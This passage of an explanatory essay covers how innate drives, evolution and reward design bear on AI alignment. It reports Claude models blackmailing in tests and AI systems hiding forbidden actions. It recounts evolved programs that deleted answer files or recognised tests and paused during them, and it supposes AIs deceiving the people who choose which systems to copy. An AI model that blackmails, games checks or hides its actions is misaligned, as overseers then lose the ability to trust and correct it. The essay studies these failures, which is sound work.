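| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Good examples alone achieved little, although every one showed an AI resisting much the same temptation. The advice worked as well as the largest set of examples with a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the AI was only talking to a person who faced the dilemma. The quality of the advice was essential. Misbehaviour was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

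The advice also improved behaviour on a broader set of automated checks. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests brought its test score close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. This resembles the shortcuts that image networks learn.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what pretraining had taught. They trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories was written to match the tests. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless. The researchers don't claim it would survive training that rewards cheating. The models still gave different answers when asked "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", so they had not fully taken on the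 character in the documents.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training carries over surprisingly far. But Lindsey's account is the better guide to how dependable such training is now, because it covers newer models and behaviour outside the laboratory.

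Nobody can yet predict which traits a training run will produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. If such measurements prove reliable, developers could detect a bad bias while it is becoming more common, instead of waiting to see how the finished model behaves.

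## Whether selection over generations is necessary

People have written useful biases by hand, and programs have found others without selection over generations, by following gradients or testing lists of candidates. But selection might still be the only workable source of a complete set of drives, one that keeps a capable learner fed, curious and sociable, and stops it from tampering with its own reward signal, for a whole lifetime. So far only animals have anything like that, and there are four arguments that this is not a coincidence.

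### The regress of evaluations

Batali and Grundy argue that an animal can't have learned all of its evaluations. Learning improves behaviour only if something evaluates the changes it makes. If the animal learned to make that evaluation, something else must have guided that learning, and this chain can't go back forever. For example, a child learns that coins are good because they buy sweets. If the child also had to learn that sweets are good, it must already have found something else good.

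The argument that learning requires some innate evaluation is sound, and it applies to machines too. A curious agent's reward for novelty is built in, and a network that only learns to predict still needs a built-in measure of error. But a person can supply the evaluation, as Hinton and Nowlan did in their simulation, so the argument doesn't show that it must evolve.

Experimenters' own preferences evolved, so the biases they design still trace back to natural selection. Selection can begin without any evaluator, because a creature whose drives make it starve leaves no offspring, whether or not anything judges starving to be bad. This explains how evaluations could arise in a world that had none. Engineers, however, can already evaluate outcomes, and they can reward a program for checkmate even though checkmate never helped their ancestors reproduce.

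### Too many rules to write

Another argument is that an animal depends on so many innate rules that nobody could write them all. Byrnes doubts this. In his review of Gareth Leng's book on the hypothalamus, he estimates that a reasonably complete description of what the human hypothalamus does would take a few thousand lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. He has low confidence in this number, which leaves out the brainstem's innate rules.

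His main reason is that only about 25,000 genes build the whole brain and body. This is weak support, because the same gene can act in many places and at many times, and the genome as a whole has room for millions of lines. Some of the anatomy he describes allows a better test. In a 2019 study, Larry Swanson and colleagues divided the hypothalamus into 65 regions on each side and found 7,982 of the 16,770 possible connections among them. Many regions also contain several unrelated groups of cells, and the arcuate nucleus has at least a dozen. The table converts these figures into rough numbers of lines, using illustrative guesses for how many lines to allow per connection, cell group or cell type.

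| What to count | Calculation | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the hypothalamus, one line each, counting mirror images once | 7,982 / 2 | about 4,000 |
| Cell groups in the hypothalamus, if every region had a dozen, ten lines each | 65 × 12 × 10 | 7,800 |
| Cell types in all the steering regions, if there are 3,000, ten lines each | 3,000 × 10 | 30,000 |
| What the genome could hold, at 50 characters a line | 750,000,000 / 50 | 15 million |

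The assumption of 3,000 cell types fits the atlases that Chen and Macosko review, which found thousands of types in the mouse brain, with the greatest variety in the steering regions. Byrnes's estimate for the hypothalamus therefore looks reasonable, and the whole steering subsystem might need ten times as much code. The learning subsystem could add more. Marblestone suggested to Patel that evolution may have given different brain areas different measures of error, which switch on at different stages of development. Even so, programmers routinely write software far longer than 30,000 lines.

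However, a short rule can be hard to implement. "If a face is in view, look at it" requires a way to detect faces. Discovering the rules is also slow. Andrew Schally's team processed tissue from 165,000 pigs to isolate 800 micrograms of a single hypothalamic hormone. Once researchers understand a rule, it can be very simple. For example, a rat's brain releases a chemical after a meal that triggers the release of oxytocin, which makes the rat seek company and sex instead of food. People don't share this mechanism, since eating releases a different hormone in humans. An engineer needn't copy most such rules, because they regulate bodily functions that a robot doesn't have, such as heart rate.

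The remaining argument is that the rules must work together. Singh and colleagues found that a penalty for thirst helped their simulated agent only if the size of the penalty was within a narrow range. With 5,000 rules and three possible strengths for each, there are 3⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Nobody could choose among them by intuition, but evolution didn't test them all either. It improved existing animals a little at a time, and other searches can also make gradual improvements. Designers will therefore probably need a search, but it doesn't follow that the search must use generations.

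### Loopholes nobody foresaw

Designers can close only the loopholes they think of, whereas natural selection also works against ones that nobody foresaw. An animal that finds a new way to feel satisfied while it starves leaves fewer descendants, and so do relatives that inherit the same weakness. Hamidi and Deacon make a related point in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025). Selection produced flying, seeing and hearing, which look like separate goals, through one minimal test of whether an animal survived long enough to reproduce.

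This is a real advantage over a reward function that scores one moment at a time. But simulated evolution doesn't automatically share it, because somebody has to write the test that decides which agents reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of colleagues first circulated in 2018, collects cases in which evolving programs exploited that test:

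- Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve walking or crawling and scored them by their speed. Some evolved into tall, stiff towers that simply fell over.
- A program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software. When it had to repair a sorting program, one solution always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. On another task, the score depended on matching a file of correct answers, and the evolved program deleted the file.
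- Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

Ofria then made the test look like the programs' normal environment. The programs evolved to use their faster copying method only some of the time, at random. A program that used it half the time had an even chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by measuring copying speed in the normal environment.

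These anecdotes can't show how often evolution exploits a test, but they do show that selection over whole lifetimes, like any other optimiser, can meet the stated criterion without achieving what the designer intended. Fitness in the world of Ofria's programs meant copying themselves, and his test was one more threat to that copying. Natural evolution doesn't have this problem, because reproduction isn't a proxy for another goal.

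Natural selection also leaves many loopholes in place. It can't remove a weakness that was never exposed in any ancestor, which is why rats have no evolved defense against a wire that stimulates the hypothalamus. Weaknesses that rarely cause harm are nearly as hard to remove. By a standard rule of thumb in population genetics, chance outweighs selection when a trait changes fitness by less than about 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. With 10,000 breeding individuals, that threshold is 1 in 20,000. If a flaw ruins the life of only one carrier in 100,000, selection will probably not remove it.

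Designers can judge an agent's whole life without breeding agents, as Singh's team did with a fixed list of reward functions. They can also watch how an agent gets its score and reject a trick that raises it, which selection can't do. The advantage comes from testing complete lives under varied conditions, and evolution has done far more of this than any laboratory. But a laboratory can deliberately create conditions that would be rare in nature.

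### A slow check on fast learners

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, gives a more general reason for wanting selection. Fast learners use convenient signals that can mislead them, so they need a slower outer process that responds to actual outcomes, even if only rarely and crudely. For example, a company can track its daily users and plan with sophisticated software, but if nobody pays for the product, it eventually goes bankrupt.

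Selection over generations is slow because each outcome provides so little information. If a company makes a billion decisions and then fails, that single yes-or-no result isn't enough to tell which decisions were mistakes. Selection therefore has to compare many lives. According to Gwern, in a 2017 comparison on Atari games, even simple methods that trace the score back through the network needed 3 to 10 times fewer samples than an evolutionary method.

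Learning and selection can work well together. In 2018 DeepMind trained 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in a video game. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect many of these rewards and still lose, so an outer process compared the agents by who won and replaced weak players with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations included changes to the internal rewards. This was selection, but the copies kept what the originals had learned instead of starting untrained.

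A check on a learner can work without reproduction. Bankruptcy, for example, stops bad companies even though good ones don't reproduce. Gwern thinks companies don't improve as animals or programs do because a successful company can't copy itself accurately, even though companies vary and some fail. So a check can limit how badly a learner goes wrong without producing better learners. Improvements accumulate only if there is some way to keep them, such as copying or an engineer repeatedly editing the same program.

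Pain checks behavior within a single lifetime. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to build a substitute for people who could no longer feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. His team made gloves and socks that measured pressure and heat and warned the wearer. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the team added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on. Gwern concludes that pain has to hurt and that people must not be able to turn it off at will, because they can't be trusted to take a mere warning into account when they plan.

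Evolution built the circuits for pain, but Brand's device ran into difficulty because patients could disable it, not because it was designed. A learner needs an outcome that it can't fake or disconnect and that stays closely tied to what matters. Reproduction is such an outcome only if reproduction is what matters. If AI systems survived by being copied, selection would favour whatever got them copied, which could include deceiving the people who choose which systems to copy.

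Selection can also happen within one animal's lifetime. When the immune system meets a new germ, the cells whose randomly assembled antibodies happen to fit it multiply. Hamidi and Deacon discuss theories in which patterns of brain activity similarly copy themselves into neighbouring circuits, with variations, and the more successful patterns spread. They suggest that even reward functions might arise this way, but admit that such mechanisms in the brain are hypothetical. If they exist, something must still determine which patterns count as successful, and the regress argument applies to that too.

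### Selection as a climb up a gradient

If selection is necessary, it should do something that other methods can't. Grimmer derives an equation that suggests it doesn't, at least under certain conditions. In Grimmer's model, a creature's genotype is a list of numbers, φ. Each creature has one parent and inherits its φ with small random errors, which follow a bell curve with variance μ². A genotype's fitness, F(φ), is its average number of offspring. Multiplying the number of creatures at each φ by F(φ), then blurring the result to account for mutation, gives the next generation.

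Suppose the population forms a bell curve with variance σ². If log F is close to a straight line across the population, multiplying by F shifts the curve and leaves its width unchanged. Mutation then widens it:

new average φ = old average φ + σ² × slope of log F

new variance = σ² + μ²

For example, if σ² is 0.04 and the slope is 0.5, a creature 0.2 above the average has e^(0.1), or about 1.11, times as many offspring as an average one, and a creature 0.2 below has about 0.90 times as many. The average rises by 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. With twice the variance it would rise by 0.04, and with no variance it wouldn't change. The variance scales the step, as the learning rate does in gradient descent.

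The variance grows every generation, so eventually the straight-line approximation fails. Grimmer avoids this by following one randomly chosen part of the population at a time. Choosing a part whose variance is smaller by β² adds a random shift, also with variance β², to the average:

new average φ = old average φ + σ² × slope of log F + random shift

The lineage moves up the gradient of log fitness with random noise, and the gradient changes as each generation meets a new environment. Engineers call this noisy stochastic gradient ascent. A researcher can recover what happens to the whole population by simulating many lineages and weighting them by fitness.

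Grimmer then adds a simple model of childhood. Young birds must identify predators, and each mistake carries a probability ε of death. If fₙ is the chance of a mistake on attack number n, then

log F = log(1 − εf₁) + log(1 − εf₂) + … , with one term for each attack

If each mistake has a probability ε = 0.1 of killing a bird, a bird that makes six mistakes while learning has a 53 per cent chance of surviving (0.9⁶), while one that makes two has an 81 per cent chance (0.9²), even if both would end up equally skilled. Selection therefore favours good performance throughout learning. The sum of mistakes over the learning period has the same form as the objective in MAML++, a version of the MAML method that counts performance after every learning step, not just the last. One part of the sum's slope gives the change that would improve the bird's starting connections, and another gives the change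 that would improve its learning rule, so the environment determines how much knowledge becomes innate.

Grimmer presents the result as a way to simulate evolution efficiently. The result also counts against the claim that selection is necessary, because if a lineage only follows a fitness gradient, a program that can calculate the gradient can produce much the same changes without births or deaths.

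The assumptions limit both conclusions. Real genes are made of discrete letters, most animals have two parents, and a single mutation can disable a whole gene. Log fitness must also be fairly smooth across the population. Without learning, fitness in Hinton and Nowlan's problem is flat everywhere except at one point, so there is no slope to follow. The equation also takes F as given, so an engineer still has to decide what counts as fitness and calculate how it depends on the starting point, which is difficult for a long lifetime.

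Unlike most people, Grimmer reads Sutton's Bitter Lesson as an objection only to innate structure that is coded by hand. On this reading, an engineer who writes a learning rule by hand goes against the lesson as much as one who writes rules of grammar, and both should use large amounts of computation to find the structure instead. This seems right, and Oh and colleagues did discover a learning rule this way. But they found it by gradient descent, so the lesson gives no special support to evolution.

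Grimmer estimates that a line of human ancestors going back 100,000 years heard about 730 billion words, at 20,000 a day, while GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This comparison overstates the information available to natural selection. Training adjusts a language model's weights in response to every token, whereas the hundreds of millions of words each ancestor heard could influence which genes spread only through their effect on survival and reproduction.

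### Is AI development like evolution?

Many writers on AI risk have used evolution as a model of how AI will develop. Natural selection, a simple outer process, produced the human brain, which learns far faster than selection does. Perhaps gradient descent will similarly produce a powerful learner that nobody designed or understands.

Byrnes rejects this comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with the broad abilities of a person. He argues against a combination of three claims: that an automatic search will find the AGI, that this search will do most of the design work, and that the system will then work without further help from the search. He thinks any two could be true together. In his preferred comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome,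 and training corresponds to a human lifetime.

His first reason is that people have copied nature before without selection over generations. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, worked out some principles of flight, built things and tested them. A critic could answer that a test flight quickly shows whether an aeroplane works, whereas a flaw in a drive may appear only after years or in unusual circumstances.

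Byrnes also argued that automatic search suits programs that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run, such as one that recognises trucks, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute and rest on a few simple principles. He observed that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm and that automatic searches had only adjusted settings. The discovered learning rule is now a counterexample, although its discoverers still fixed the structure of the agents that used it.

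His test gives no clear answer for reward functions. Calculating a reward takes little computation, but finding out whether the reward is a good one takes a whole training run. A reward function of a few thousand lines is also much more complicated than gradient descent and much simpler than a trained image-recognition network. Byrnes expects people to write the reward. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes a place for it in the code where programmers "can put whatever they want". He expects them to start with something easy and continue by trial and error. This prediction about what engineers will do gives no assurance that the result will be safe.

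Pope's objection concerns how much learning passes between generations. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) addresses the fear that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep AI safe, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. Pope estimates that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Most animals lose nearly everything they learned when they die, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

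On this account, the leap happened because evolution had been wasting almost all learning. AI developers put most of their computing power into the model they keep, rather than training a model for a billion steps, deleting it and then making one small change to the next. They therefore can't get a comparable leap by ending such waste. Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly if AI systems do AI research, but for different reasons.

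One reply is that language models now often reason at great length before training changes their weights, which looks more like an inner learner with its own lifetime. The resemblance is limited because training can adjust the model in response to the reasoning itself, whereas natural selection has no access to an animal's thoughts. The model also keeps its weights from one problem to the next.

Pope also denies that modern people show what happens when a trained system is placed in new conditions. Pope argues that people alive today learned their habits in the modern world, so they and their distant ancestors are like two separate training runs of the same system, not one trained system moved to a new place. This is a fair point about learned habits, but it is weaker for innate rewards, which have changed much less. A designer who writes a reward function and reuses it in a new environment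 would face much the same risk, even if every agent started learning from scratch there.

### When evolved biases fail

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill to get food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, because it triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural object does. In Western Australia in the 1980s, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles, which had the colour and shine of a female but were much larger.

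Such errors are to be expected from crude innate detectors. A preference for anything long, thin and red works as well as an exact picture of a bill if nothing else near the nest is long, thin and red. Selection therefore doesn't favor a more accurate detector until something like the rod is introduced. People have made many similar stimuli for themselves, and Chen and Macosko list processed sugar, addictive substances and social media.

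Even a perfect detector would not protect against drugs. A better sense of taste would keep someone from eating a sugar substitute with no calories, but it would not help against heroin, which acts on circuits further along. Concentrated drugs are recent, so evolution has had little time to produce defenses against them.

A bias can also fail without any unusual stimulus. Caribou begin their migration according to day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. For a long time, the migration coincided with the plants' growth. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier, but the caribou still leave at the same day length, which now corresponds to a later stage of plant growth.

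Selection can correct such errors, but slowly. A genetic variant that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring would take about 920 generations, or 23,000 years in humans, to spread from 1 per cent of a population to 99 per cent. Refined sugar has been cheap for perhaps ten generations. Medicine can act faster. Chen and Macosko describe early success in treating addiction with drugs that imitate the hormone GLP-1, which acts on hundreds of cell groups in the steering subsystem as well as on learning regions. Here people are adjusting evolved drives without fully understanding how those drives work.

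### Did evolution succeed with humans?

Contraception is the most disputed case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that natural selection had optimised humans for a single measure, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts a person's own offspring and their effect on relatives' offspring, in proportion to how many genes they share. Yet people don't try to maximise it, and once contraception was available, many chose to have sex without having children. If selection for one goal produced minds that want something else, training an AI on a goal may do so too.

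Critics of this argument say that selection never had one fixed target. Light-coloured peppered moths were common in England until soot darkened the trees. Birds then caught more of the light moths, and dark ones took over. After the air became cleaner, light moths returned. Fitness measured how strongly selection favoured each colour, but it wasn't itself a trait of the moths. On this view, selection similarly favoured ancestors who wanted sex, cared for children and sought respect, and people have kept these motives to a remarkable degree. People also limited their families long before modern contraception, and foragers generally had fewer children than farmers.

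Others argue that the human brain has been very successful at copying genes, since there are more than eight billion people. Selection acts on many varied individuals, and nobody should expect each of them to pursue fitness perfectly.

This reply depends on counting only up to the present. The United Nations estimates that birth rates in more than half of all countries are already too low to keep their populations constant without migration. Selection may eventually favour people who want more children, but that would take many generations. The past also fits more than one description of the goal, so it can't settle which is right. If people someday replaced their DNA with some other material, or lived on as computer programs, that would be a complete failure if the goal was copies of DNA, but it might be a triumph if the goal was copies of the information in DNA.

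If people cared about genetic fitness itself, men would pay large sums to become sperm donors, but sperm banks pay them instead. So selection for an outcome can produce a mind that doesn't want that outcome. This doesn't show how often the same would happen with AI, because developers, unlike natural selection, can reward the same thing throughout training, watch what a system learns, and change the reward when it goes wrong. But natural selection also has no goal, so a species that prospers while wanting things other than genetic fitness fails only by a standard that people supply. Developers do have a goal, and an AI that wanted something else would fail by their standard however widely it spread.
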